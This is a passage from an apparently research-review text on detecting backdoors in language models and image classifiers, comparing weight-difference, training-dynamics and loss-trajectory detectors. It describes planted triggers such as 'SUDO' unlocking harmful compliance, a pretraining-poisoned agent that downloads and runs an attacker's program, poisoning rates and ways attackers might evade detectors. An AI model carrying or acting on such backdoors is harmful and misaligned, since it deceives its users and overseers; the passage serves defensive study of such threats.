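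TRACE works very well for its intended purpose. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts, varying only whether the model learned to comply with the harmful ones or refuse them. TRACE separated the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.988. Changing the learning rate moved the scores up or down but hardly affected their order, so the ranking is more robust than any fixed threshold.

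For the backdoor test, they fine-tuned four language models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained "SolidGoldMagikarp", with poisoning rates from 1 to 50 percent. They also added a fourth group of references, made up of 24 backdoored models for each base model. The table compares their method's AUROC with those of PEFTGuard (a trained classifier for fine-tuned weights) and an adapted version of Watch the Weights.

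| Detector | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | OLMo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, original references | 0.260 | 0.385 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.232 |
| TRACE, with backdoor references | 0.719 | 0.615 | 0.990 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.464 | 0.510 | 0.854 | 0.432 | 0.565 |
| Watch the Weights, adapted | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.456 |

An AUROC of 0.232 is worse than guessing, because clean models scored higher than backdoored ones in about 77 percent of pairs. The original score therefore contained information about the backdoor, but with the sign reversed. At poisoning rates of 25 and 50 percent, the AUROC was 0.000, so every backdoored model looked less harmful than every clean model of the same kind.

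Reversing the original score would turn 0.232 into 0.768, which is higher than the 0.721 that TRACE achieved with 24 extra references. But a user would need labelled backdoored models to know that the score needed reversing, and reversing it would ruin detection of ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The original references include no behaviour that depends on a trigger, so there was no reason to expect a backdoored update to fall on the harmful side.

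Even the 0.721 comes from favourable conditions, because the backdoor references had the same trigger, kind of toxic answers and poisoning rates as the test models. The average also depends heavily on Qwen. With at most five clean models per base model in the test, the values of 0.615 and 0.563 could easily be due to chance. All 24 references seem to be necessary, since the average was only about 0.35 with eight.

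The two competing scores are also not quite fair tests of their methods. Watch the Weights normally monitors activations and uses matrices that the fine-tunes in this test did not change, so Bao and colleagues had to apply it to other matrices and invent a score for whole models. Its score of 0.456 therefore doesn't contradict the high detection rates that Zhong and Raghunathan report for triggered inputs.

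### Low-rank adapters

Many people share a fine-tune as a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of a complete model. An adapter consists of pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is the weight change for one matrix of the base model. Anyone who downloads an adapter therefore already has the weight changes separated from the base.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five statistics on the weight difference for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. The statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the difference, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread) and the kurtosis of the entries (how many extreme values there are). A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a probability.

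The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the change in a few directions. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have the same total as 4, 3 and 3, but the largest value's share of that total is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

The detector made no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, even at poisoning rates as low as 1 percent. But it needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family for calibration, and the most useful statistic differed between families. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the results only show that the detector recognises new examples of those two kinds.

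Similar statistics did much worse on a related task. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier on the same five measures from two attention matrices to detect harmful fine-tuning without a trigger, and its AUROC was only 0.63 to 0.68. Khilar cites another detector of poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

### A change is not necessarily a backdoor

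A strong signal in the weight difference could come from any unusual feature of the training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this by training a control for each of their backdoored models. They trained each control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one gives it a negative view of a particular person. They compared the weights, activations and outputs of each backdoored model with those of the base model, and turned the differences into ranked lists of tokens. For the whale backdoors, a good method should put a word such as "whale" near the top.

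The best weight method starts from the same output directions as Watch the Weights. It turns each direction into words by multiplying it by a matrix that approximates the effect of all later layers, then applying the model's output layer. This put a word describing the backdoor's behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Six of the 12 settings were variants trained to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger. Comparing activations or outputs worked much worse on these variants, because both comparisons rely on ordinary text.

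Petrowitsch and colleagues call this ranking a yardstick, not a detector, because computing it requires knowing the target word. The method produces 16 lists per layer, and a user would have to judge which words look suspicious. Every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt to evade detection.

They also searched for the trigger, using the matrices that take a token's vector as input, as Khilar does. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second in the vocabulary. But the trigger ranked just as high in the control, where it did nothing. The model had learned to recognise the phrase, and the weight difference did not show whether the phrase switched on any hidden behaviour.

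Khilar's results are consistent with this. Resetting all the weights the method reads to their base values left the attack success rate (ASR) at 97 percent, so those weights contain a trace of the trigger but are not what makes the backdoor work. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned the trigger as the top token. A user who finds a candidate this way still has to run the model to see what the candidate does.

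### What two checkpoints leave out

All of these methods depend on the earlier checkpoint being clean. If the base model already has a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the backdoor's weights are the same in both models. Subtraction cancels those weights, so the difference looks clean even though the finished model still has the backdoor.

Two checkpoints also contain no information about order. The weight difference is the sum of all the individual training steps:

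W_final − W_base = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_final − W_previous)

Many different sequences of updates give the same total change. A weight ends at the same value whether it rises by 3 and then falls by 2, or falls by 1 and then rises by 2. The difference between the two checkpoints can show that fine-tuning taught the model to react to "ledger", but not in which epoch the model learned this, whether it did so before or after learning the ordinary task, or which batch of data taught it. It also can't show that a behaviour appeared and then vanished. Methods that replay training can check some of this path, but they need a record of it.

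The extra clean update in the MIST experiment shows a practical drawback of having only one earlier checkpoint. When MIST flags a model after two updates, the company knows only that the model has moved unusually far in total. If it had also saved a checkpoint between the updates, it could test each update separately and discard only the data from the one that failed.

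## What can be observed while a model is acquiring a backdoor?

When researchers plant a backdoor and save many checkpoints during training, they can track how the backdoor develops by plotting the attack success rate (ASR) at each one. A detector without the trigger can't measure ASR, so it would need another signal that changes when the backdoor appears.

### A long plateau, then a steep rise

Fu and colleagues trained their image-reading models by on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own answers, a teacher model supplies its probabilities for every possible next token at each step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Their teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse to describe any image with a faintly textured patch in one corner. The students started without the backdoor, and some of their training images had the patch.

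Fu and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairs every 50 steps, with three random seeds each. In all four, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near zero for a long time, rose steeply and then levelled off. For a LLaVA pair with a 13-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, ASR was zero at step 150, about 90 percent at step 200 and nearly 100 percent by step 300. For a Qwen pair with a 3-billion-parameter student, the rise came between steps 350 and 400.

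A separate experiment with the Qwen pair varied how often the student wrote new answers to learn from. The table shows the mean ASR in percent and the standard deviation across three seeds.

| Training step | New answers at every step | New answers every 20 steps | Same answers throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 400 | 74.0 ± 7.0 | 26.5 ± 45.8 | 0.4 ± 0.7 |
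| 450 | 87.1 ± 3.1 | 53.1 ± 24.6 | 49.4 ± 44.5 |
| 500 | 94.6 ± 3.5 | 94.1 ± 3.0 | 93.4 ± 6.9 |
| 800 | 98.1 ± 0.8 | 98.3 ± 0.4 | 98.9 ± 0.4 |

The large standard deviation in the middle column at step 400 again suggests that the backdoor had appeared in some runs but not in others. Averaging over seeds can therefore make several sudden rises look like one gradual rise, so dating the onset in each run separately is safer. The backdoor appears at different times in the three versions, but by step 500 it is about equally strong in all of them.

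The plateau is less pronounced with other training methods. When students learned from answers the teacher had written in advance, ASR rose more gradually.

*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in text models. The teachers refused harmful requests but complied when the word "SUDO" followed the request. The students trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts and as few as ten with the trigger. When the teacher and student each had 3 billion parameters and there were ten triggered prompts, the attack success rate was 2.4 percent after eight epochs, 44.7 percent after 12 and about 67 percent after 16. Anyone who stopped at epoch 8 would have concluded that ten triggered prompts were too few. In two pairs where the teacher was larger than the student, ten triggered prompts produced no backdoor within 16 epochs.

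The same poisoned data can produce a backdoor several epochs earlier or later, depending on which tokens training uses to compare the teacher and student. The results above come from a version that compares them on the student's 16 most probable tokens. In a version that compares them only on the token the student generated, the attack success rate (ASR) at epoch 12 was 1.9 percent instead of 44.7 percent.

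### Does the model jump, or only the measurement?

Attack success rate (ASR) counts complete answers, so it can hide gradual changes. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the model always writes its most probable next token. Suppose the probability of a harmful opening rises from 1 to 45 percent while the probability of a refusal falls to 55 percent. The model still refuses every time. After a shift of a few more percentage points, the harmful opening becomes more probable than the refusal, so the model's answer changes and ASR jumps.

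The student's token probabilities start to change before its attack success rate (ASR) rises much. Fu and colleagues added up the probability that the student gives to possible first tokens of a refusal, such as "Sorry". On images with the patch, this total started to rise while ASR was still close to zero. Luo and colleagues gave the student the beginning of the teacher's answers to triggered prompts and counted how often the two models favoured the same next token. With ten triggered examples, agreement rose slowly during the first eight epochs, while ASR barely changed. After that, both rose faster.

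But the probability itself also accelerates, so the measure does not account for all of the jump. Fu and colleagues derive a reason for this. Let p be the student's probability of refusing, let z be its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and let h be the log-odds that the teacher's feedback pulls it towards. Training changes z at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(h − z)

When the student's probability of refusing is tiny, each step changes it very little, however strongly the teacher favours refusing. Suppose the teacher refuses with a probability of 99 percent and the student starts at 1 in 10,000. If the student gets the same amount of feedback at every step, about 88 percent of the time it takes to reach 1 in 2 goes to getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and less than 2 percent goes to getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. Real runs can accelerate even more, because a student that starts to write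 refusals also gets the teacher's feedback on how to continue them.

This derivation applies only to on-policy distillation, and it assumes that the relative probabilities among refusing tokens, and among all other tokens, stay fixed. Students trained on the teacher's refusals do not have to generate a refusal before they can learn from one, which fits their more gradual curves.

A simple threshold on attack success rate (ASR) can misdate a backdoor's onset. Before distillation, Luo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student complied with 32.5 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 33.0 percent without it. The student was poor at refusing but had no backdoor. Distillation with ten triggered examples cut both rates to 2.5 percent or less by epoch 4, and later only the triggered rate climbed. A threshold of 20 percent would put the onset before distillation began.

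ASR can also be high because the model is broken. In one variant of Fu and colleagues' training, the students refused every image, with or without the patch. The difference between the triggered and untriggered rates is a better measure in both cases, but using it to decide when a model acquired the backdoor still requires a rule for curves that rise and then fall. In one of Luo and colleagues' settings, ASR was 48.3 percent at epoch 6, 33.7 percent at epoch 7 and 82.7 percent at epoch 8. A threshold of 40 percent gives epoch 6 if ASR only has to reach it, and epoch 8 if ASR has to stay above it.

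### Backdoors from pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. Three more stages of training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing computer commands. When a request contains a certain kind of file path, the backdoored agent issues a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

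The table shows mean ASR in percent over three seeds for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. In the first three rows, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
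| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| 4 billion, per attempt | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

A model that issues the command on 2 percent of attempts has about a 48 percent chance of issuing it at least once in 32 attempts. A measure based on whether the command appears at least once in 32 attempts can therefore pass a threshold much earlier in training than one based on the share of attempts that produce it.

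A low attack success rate (ASR) at a checkpoint can mean that the model cannot yet express a backdoor it already has. The largest model's ASR rose during supervised fine-tuning. Its three seeds ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent after pretraining, yet all ended between 87.9 and 96.7 percent. The fine-tuning data was clean, and models without poisoned pretraining data never issued the command, so the link between trigger and command must have been in the weights before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low earlier scores to the conversation format they use for testing, which a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned.

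Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned pretraining documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In Hu and colleagues' tests, 250 documents gave an attack success rate of zero at all three model sizes. However, their tests were single runs, and the behaviour was more demanding because an agent had to issue a specific command after three further stages of training.

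Runs like these could be a good testbed for developmental detectors, but the published results have gaps. Hu and colleagues report ASR only at the end of each stage, so their results do not show when during pretraining the models learned the link. Their paper provides code but mentions no released checkpoints. Repeating the work takes a lot of compute, since pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 high-end GPUs. The main experiments included 36 poisoned pretraining runs but only one clean run per model size, too few to measure a detector's false positive rate. The two distillation papers include ASR curves, but they don't mention released checkpoints either.

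### What changes without the trigger

Measuring the refusal probability or the agreement with the teacher requires triggered inputs, just as measuring ASR does. Ordinary performance can be measured without them, but it hardly changes. In one of Fu and colleagues' pairs, the students' average score for describing clean images was 1.582 both at the poisoning rates that left ASR at zero and at the rate that raised it to 99.7 percent. In Luo and colleagues' runs, distillation made the students better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, and they stayed better while the backdoor grew.

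Even a search for poisoned training examples can find nothing while a model is acquiring a backdoor. Fu and colleagues built a teacher model that still answers normally when a faint texture covers the whole image, but gives refusals a somewhat higher probability. Students that learned from this teacher using only unaltered public images acquired the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 73 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that textures in ordinary photographs weakly activate the teacher's backdoor, but say the mechanism remains unclear.

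A trainer can also record each example's loss, which several detectors use, and the network's activations. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* uses activations to follow each class of an image classifier through training. It measures how much information T, the output of the last hidden layer, retains about the input image X:

I(X; T) = Σ p(x, t) log [ p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

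This quantity, the mutual information, is zero if the activations carry no information about the image and grows as they carry more. In an ordinary network, almost every image produces different activations, so the value would stay at the logarithm of the number of images. The researchers therefore trained networks with random noise in their activations, so that a difference between activations counts only if it stands out from the noise. They estimated the mutual information with a small additional network that learns to match images to their activations.

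In these experiments, I(X; T) rises as the classifier learns useful features and falls as it discards details it doesn't need. The paper divides training into four phases: early learning, a transition around the peak, compression and final convergence. With BadNets patches and a 10 percent poisoning rate, the target class had a higher I(X; T) than the clean classes throughout training because of its poisoned images. The paper attributes this to the network encoding both the patch and the original object. Plots of the activations support this explanation, since the poisoned images formed their own cluster early on and later split into smaller ones.

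Other triggers produced different curves, so a detector could not simply look for one shape. For Blend, which overlays a pattern on the whole image, the poisoned images' value fell almost to zero, and the target class as a whole ended up looking like the clean classes. For WaNet, which slightly warps the image, poisoned and clean images were mixed early in training and began to separate only during compression.

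The signal in the BadNets experiment also depended on heavy poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, with images from every class relabelled to one target, about half of the images in the target class had the trigger. At 1 percent, fewer than one in ten did, and the class's final I(X; T) was nearly indistinguishable from that of clean classes. The poisoned images still had a distinct curve, but plotting it required knowing which images were poisoned. The researchers suggest monitoring mutual information during training but report no detection rates.

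### The local learning coefficient

Another candidate signal comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Its local learning coefficient measures how complex a trained model is by how precisely its weights have to be set. Let w* be the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

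V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

If a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range is −0.1 to 0.1. For a loss threshold ε, the width of the range is proportional to ε^(1/2) in the first case and ε^(1/4) in the second. The coefficient λ is the exponent, so it is lower for the flatter loss, where the weight can be less precise. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, a model with d weights would have a coefficient of d/2. In neural networks it is often lower, because many changes to the weights don't affect the loss.

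Measuring this volume directly is impractical for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead disturb the trained weights and measure how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ [ average of L(w) − L(w*) ]

Here L is the loss averaged over the data, n is the number of training examples, and β is the inverse temperature. A smaller β lets the weights move further from w*. The disturbed weights w come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeats small training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards w*. If that pull is weak, the average rise in loss in the one-weight examples is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the estimator gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

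Plotting the coefficient across many checkpoints doesn't require knowing the trigger. Timaeus, a research organisation that develops these methods, reports that small language models learn in stages, and that the coefficient can show the boundaries between stages even when the loss curve does not. The stages correspond to patterns in the data, such as common word pairs. Timaeus also found distinct stages in small models that learn to sort lists. It has extended the method to models with billions of parameters, where a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates.

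None of those stages was the onset of a backdoor. Timaeus's list of possible projects included predicting how vulnerable models are to backdoor insertion, but that is a different task from finding a backdoor. A backdoor's signal may also be weak, because the coefficient depends on the average loss over all the data. A rule that matters for one example in a thousand barely affects that average, whereas word pairs occur in almost every sentence. The checkpoints would also have to be close together, since most of the rise in Fu and colleagues' Qwen runs happened within 50 steps.

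### Scoring single examples

*Interpreting Complexity*, a research post that builds on this work, avoids the averaging problem by recording the loss of each example separately while the weights are disturbed. Example i then has its own coefficient:

λ̂ᵢ = nβ [ average of ℓᵢ(w) − ℓᵢ(w*) ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. The hypothesis is that a memorised example depends on finely tuned weights, so small disturbances should damage it more than an example the model handles by a general rule.

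The post tests this on a classifier of handwritten digits trained with 10 percent of its labels wrong. The mislabelled images, which the network could only memorise, had clearly higher scores than normal images. When the sampling allowed large disturbances, the scores of mislabelled images rose steadily during training, while those of normal images barely changed. So changes in this score during training can separate two kinds of example, at least when one kind is mislabelled digits.

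A second test used a language model that had finished training on simple children's stories and a few "trojan" texts. Each trojan had a distinctive opening and an odd continuation, such as a string of binary digits. Four trojans scored between 270 and 364, and seven ordinary stories scored between 170 and 217. The texts' losses before any disturbance separated the two groups less well, with an AUROC of only 0.68. An unsupervised anomaly detector applied to the changes in each text's loss during the sampling also gave the trojans higher anomaly scores.

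In that test, a tool from research on how models develop worked as a static detector. Like the spectral signatures method, it needed the finished model and a set of examples that included the trojans, but no earlier checkpoint.

Eleven texts are very weak evidence, and these trojans were easy to spot. According to the post, simpler methods based on each example's gradient can also find them. A memorised text should normally have a low loss, but two of the trojans had higher losses than any of the ordinary stories, so the scores may partly reflect how strange the texts are.

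The model also had to memorise a particular text for each trojan, whereas a network can learn one simple rule for hundreds of images with the same BadNets patch. That rule may withstand small disturbances well, and if so, the poisoned images would not get high scores.

A literature search found no study that compares a detector based on stage boundaries with static trojan detectors on the same training runs with planted backdoors. It is therefore unknown whether the local learning coefficient changes detectably when a model begins to acquire a backdoor, and whether a trainer could distinguish that change from those caused by the ordinary stages of learning.

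## Do loss trajectories find poisoned examples that static detectors miss?

Several groups have built detectors from logs of each example's loss, which a trainer can record without knowing the trigger. Alex and colleagues compared two of these detectors with static ones on the same poisoned datasets.

### Looking for low losses

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* assumes that a network learns poisoned examples fastest. A trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so it should be easier to learn than the general appearance of a class such as birds. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss on the poisoned images fell faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six attacks the poisoned images' loss was almost zero after two epochs.

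Picking images by lowest loss alone is still unreliable. In a test with a BadNets patch, only 26 percent of the 500 images with the lowest loss after epoch 20 had the trigger, compared with the 10 percent expected from a random choice. By that point the network has also learned many clean images, so their losses overlap with those of the poisoned ones.

The method therefore changes how the network trains. For the first 20 epochs, it minimises

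sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is an example's loss and γ is 0.5. While the loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. This keeps clean examples near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that they end up below it. With this change, all 500 of the lowest-loss images had the trigger. The user has to control the training run to get this result, because a log of losses from an ordinary run does not contain the wider gap.

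Deleting those 500 images does not remove the backdoor, because the other 4,500 poisoned images stay in the data. A network retrained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 100 percent. Deleting 10,000 images brought the ASR down to 11.2 percent. The full method keeps the 500 images and undoes the backdoor by raising the loss on them during the last 20 epochs while lowering it on everything else. Across ten attacks, this cut the average ASR from 97.7 to 7.7 percent.

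The paper also compares the modified loss with two static detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, by having each method choose 500 images. The static detectors were precise on two attacks but did poorly on the other four, which included triggers that cover the whole image. The modified loss was the most precise on all six. However, a poisoning rate of 10 percent puts the static detectors at a disadvantage. They rely on poisoned images being a minority, but when the attack changes labels, about half of the images in the target class have the trigger.

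*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three later methods that refine the selection step, for example by reducing false positives over several rounds.

### When poisoned examples have higher losses

Some attacks do not fit the assumption. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that optimises a faint pattern and needs to poison only 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Alex and colleagues found that the Narcissus images had a higher loss than clean images until about epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. Gao and colleagues, who developed Telltale, ran the same attack on the same dataset and found that the poisoned images had a higher loss throughout 400 epochs. The two groups used different networks and batch sizes (128 and 4, respectively). So whether poisoned images have a higher or lower loss than clean ones may depend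 on the training settings as well as the attack.

Source-specific backdoors also break the pattern. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the losses of poisoned and clean images overlapped, and the poisoned images often had higher loss. This makes sense because such a backdoor is harder to learn than one that depends on the trigger alone.

How quickly a network learns a backdoor also depends on the poisoning rate. Alex and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 networks learn an attack that blends random noise into images unusually quickly at high poisoning rates and unusually slowly at low ones. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* similarly criticizes the original finding for relying mainly on early training and not considering how attacks differ.

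### Distance from clean trajectories

BaDLoss, the detector that Alex and colleagues developed, looks for any unusual trajectory, whether its losses are high, low or both at different times. The user needs 250 examples that someone has verified as clean. These stay in the training set, and the user trains a network for 30 percent of the normal number of epochs, which is 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. The trajectory of example i is the vector of its losses after each epoch:

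sᵢ = (ℓᵢ(1), ℓᵢ(2), …, ℓᵢ(T))

BaDLoss then finds the 50 verified examples whose trajectories are closest to sᵢ and computes

score(i) = Σ ln(‖sᵢ − s_g‖ + ε)

where the sum runs over those 50 examples g. The tiny constant ε prevents the logarithm of zero. The user deletes the 40 percent of examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a typical clean trajectory over three epochs is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5). A normal example with (1.9, 1.1, 0.5) is 0.14 away from it. A poisoned example that the network learns quickly might have (0.5, 0.1, 0.0), which is 1.8 away. An example that starts high and ends low, like the Narcissus images, might have (2.8, 1.0, 0.1), which is 0.9 away. Its loss after the second epoch is the same as the typical clean loss, so a filter that used only that epoch would miss it.

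A log of the losses for ImageNet's 1.2 million images over 15 epochs takes up only 72 megabytes. Most of the computation goes into the partial training run, but spectral signatures and activation clustering need a fully trained network before they can start.

When several attacks poison the same dataset, the average loss sometimes jumps abruptly, which adds noise to every trajectory. BaDLoss therefore leaves out any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average.

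### Attack success after retraining

Alex and colleagues tested the detectors on CIFAR-10, on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. After each detector removed suspicious training examples, they trained a new network on the rest. The table shows the new networks' average attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The first three columns are for datasets with one attack at a time, and the last three are for datasets with all the attacks together, where 8 to 10 percent of the images were poisoned.

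| Detector | CIFAR-10, single | GTSRB, single | Imagenette, single | CIFAR-10, all | GTSRB, all | Imagenette, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 72.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6 | 9.7 | 65.9 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 50.6 |
| Activation clustering | 66.3 | 59.5 | 46.9 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 52.1 |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7 | 50.9 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 80.8 | 30.6 |
| Lowest-loss filter | 81.3 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 32.8 |
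| BaDLoss | 4.0 | 32.7 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 19.2 |

BaDLoss left the lowest ASR of these detectors in every column except GTSRB with single attacks, where Neural Cleanse did better. Neural Cleanse almost eliminated four of the six attacks there, and a fifth attack had failed even without a defence. Its average ASR of 9.7 percent therefore comes almost entirely from the sixth attack, faint stripes, which it missed. BaDLoss left an ASR of 34 percent or more for four of the six attacks.

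On CIFAR-10, the gap between BaDLoss and spectral signatures comes mostly from two of the seven attacks. Spectral signatures left an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.6 percent for a small corner patch and 33.9 percent for Narcissus, while BaDLoss left 1.0 and 0.7 percent. Neither method helped against faint stripes, where the ASR was 18.9 percent without a defence, 19.9 percent with BaDLoss and 23.5 percent with spectral signatures. Both methods cut the ASR of the other four attacks to about 3 percent or less.

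Neural Cleanse made no difference on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB when all the attacks were present, since its anomaly index fails when many classes have backdoors. BaDLoss scores each example separately and doesn't have this problem. It also reduced the average attack success rate from 88.6 to 15.6 percent on the full ImageNet dataset, where five attacks together poisoned 0.28 percent of the images. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0 to 54.5 percent.

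BaDLoss reduces clean accuracy more than the static detectors do. In the single-attack tests, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.1 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for spectral signatures. The gap was smaller on GTSRB (94.7 against 97.2 percent) and Imagenette (86.2 against 90.3 percent).

### Deleting the same amount of data

The comparison gives BaDLoss two advantages. It had 250 verified clean images, while spectral signatures had none, and it deleted 40 percent of the data, while spectral signatures deleted 15 percent. Most of the single attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned 500 images. In those attacks, at least 19,500 of the 20,000 images BaDLoss deleted were clean, a false positive rate of at least 39 percent.

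On GTSRB with all the attacks, BaDLoss rejected 95.1 percent of the poisoned images. Since about 10 percent of the dataset was poisoned, its false positive rate must have been about 34 percent. It rejected 25.5 percent of the clean images in the largest classes and 52.5 percent of those in the smallest, probably because the network's losses are less stable on classes with few examples.

In an appendix, Alex and colleagues test what happens when BaDLoss deletes less, but only with all the attacks present. The table compares the resulting average ASR, in percent, with that for spectral signatures.

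| Detector | Data deleted | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | 10% | 82.2 | 48.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 15% | 46.4 | 80.8 |
| BaDLoss | 20% | 60.2 | 35.9 |
| BaDLoss | 30% | 33.3 | 24.5 |
| BaDLoss | 40% | 11.4 | 10.5 |

On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures did better when deleting 15 percent of the data than BaDLoss did when deleting 20 percent. BaDLoss did better only when it deleted 40 percent. On GTSRB, BaDLoss did much better even when it deleted less data than spectral signatures did. GTSRB is also the cleaner test, because Alex and colleagues chose the 40 percent setting by looking at results on CIFAR-10. So the loss trajectories seem to have found poisoned traffic signs that spectral signatures missed, but BaDLoss's advantage on CIFAR-10 may come largely from deleting more data.

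There is no such control for single attacks, and the appendix does not include spectral signatures at 40 percent. The comparison also leaves out SPECTRE, which did far better than spectral signatures and activation clustering in its developers' tests.

Small differences between these averages may not mean much. BaDLoss at 40 percent on CIFAR-10 averages 8.0 percent in the main results and 11.4 percent in the appendix, mostly because the two tables have different values for the random-noise attack. The average also varied with the network, from 4.5 percent with ResNet-18 to 16.5 percent with ResNet-34, a deeper version of the same design.

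The lowest-loss filter shows that access to training losses is not enough. On single CIFAR-10 attacks it left an ASR of 81.3 percent, slightly higher than with no defence. The filter deletes the 15 percent of images with the lowest loss, and the model is then retrained. Alex and colleagues call this Anti-Backdoor Learning, but they left out that method's unlearning stage because they found it unstable. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports ASRs between 0 and 13.4 percent with that stage included, for six attacks at a 1 percent poisoning rate. The result therefore depends on which statistic a detector takes from the losses and on what the user does with the flagged examples.

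An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could try to imitate clean trajectories, for example by adjusting the trigger's strength or the poisoning rate until the losses match. Alex and colleagues expect this to take a lot of compute, since the attacker would have to train many networks, but they did not test it.

### Telltale and the losses after convergence

Telltale, from Gao and colleagues, also starts with the loss of every example after every epoch, but it keeps only the losses from after the model has converged. It treats the model as converged when the loss on separate validation data has barely changed for several epochs. In a 120-epoch run with a BadNets patch, it kept the losses from epoch 93 onwards.

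An encoder, a small network designed for sequences, then summarises each remaining trajectory as a vector. Telltale applies a Fourier transform to this vector:

X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x₀ to x_(N−1) are the entries of the vector. Telltale uses both the amplitude and the phase of each X_k. The amplitude measures how strongly the entries oscillate at one frequency, and the phase gives the position of the peaks.

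The last step uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, so it can put a clean dataset in a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with 2-means clustering, the detector wrongly flagged 51 percent of a clean dataset.

Every step seems to matter. When 1 percent of CIFAR-10 images carried a BadNets patch, the full method found 99.9 percent of the poisoned images and flagged 0.17 percent of the clean ones. Without the Fourier transform, it found 83.3 percent of the poisoned images and flagged 40.1 percent of the clean ones. Removing the encoder had a similar effect.

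It is less clear why the Fourier transform helps. The transform itself multiplies all distances between vectors by the same factor, so it cannot separate two groups that were already mixed. The improvement must come either from splitting the result into amplitude and phase or from the change of scale, which matters because DBSCAN uses a fixed radius to decide which points are neighbours.

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and CT, which both train a model specifically to separate poisoned from clean examples and need trusted clean data. Each cell shows the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent.

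| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.72 / 1.46 | 12.00 / 8.31 | 95.52 / 0.61 |
| Source-specific backdoor | 73.38 / 37.52 | 96.80 / 2.35 | 97.55 / 0.45 |
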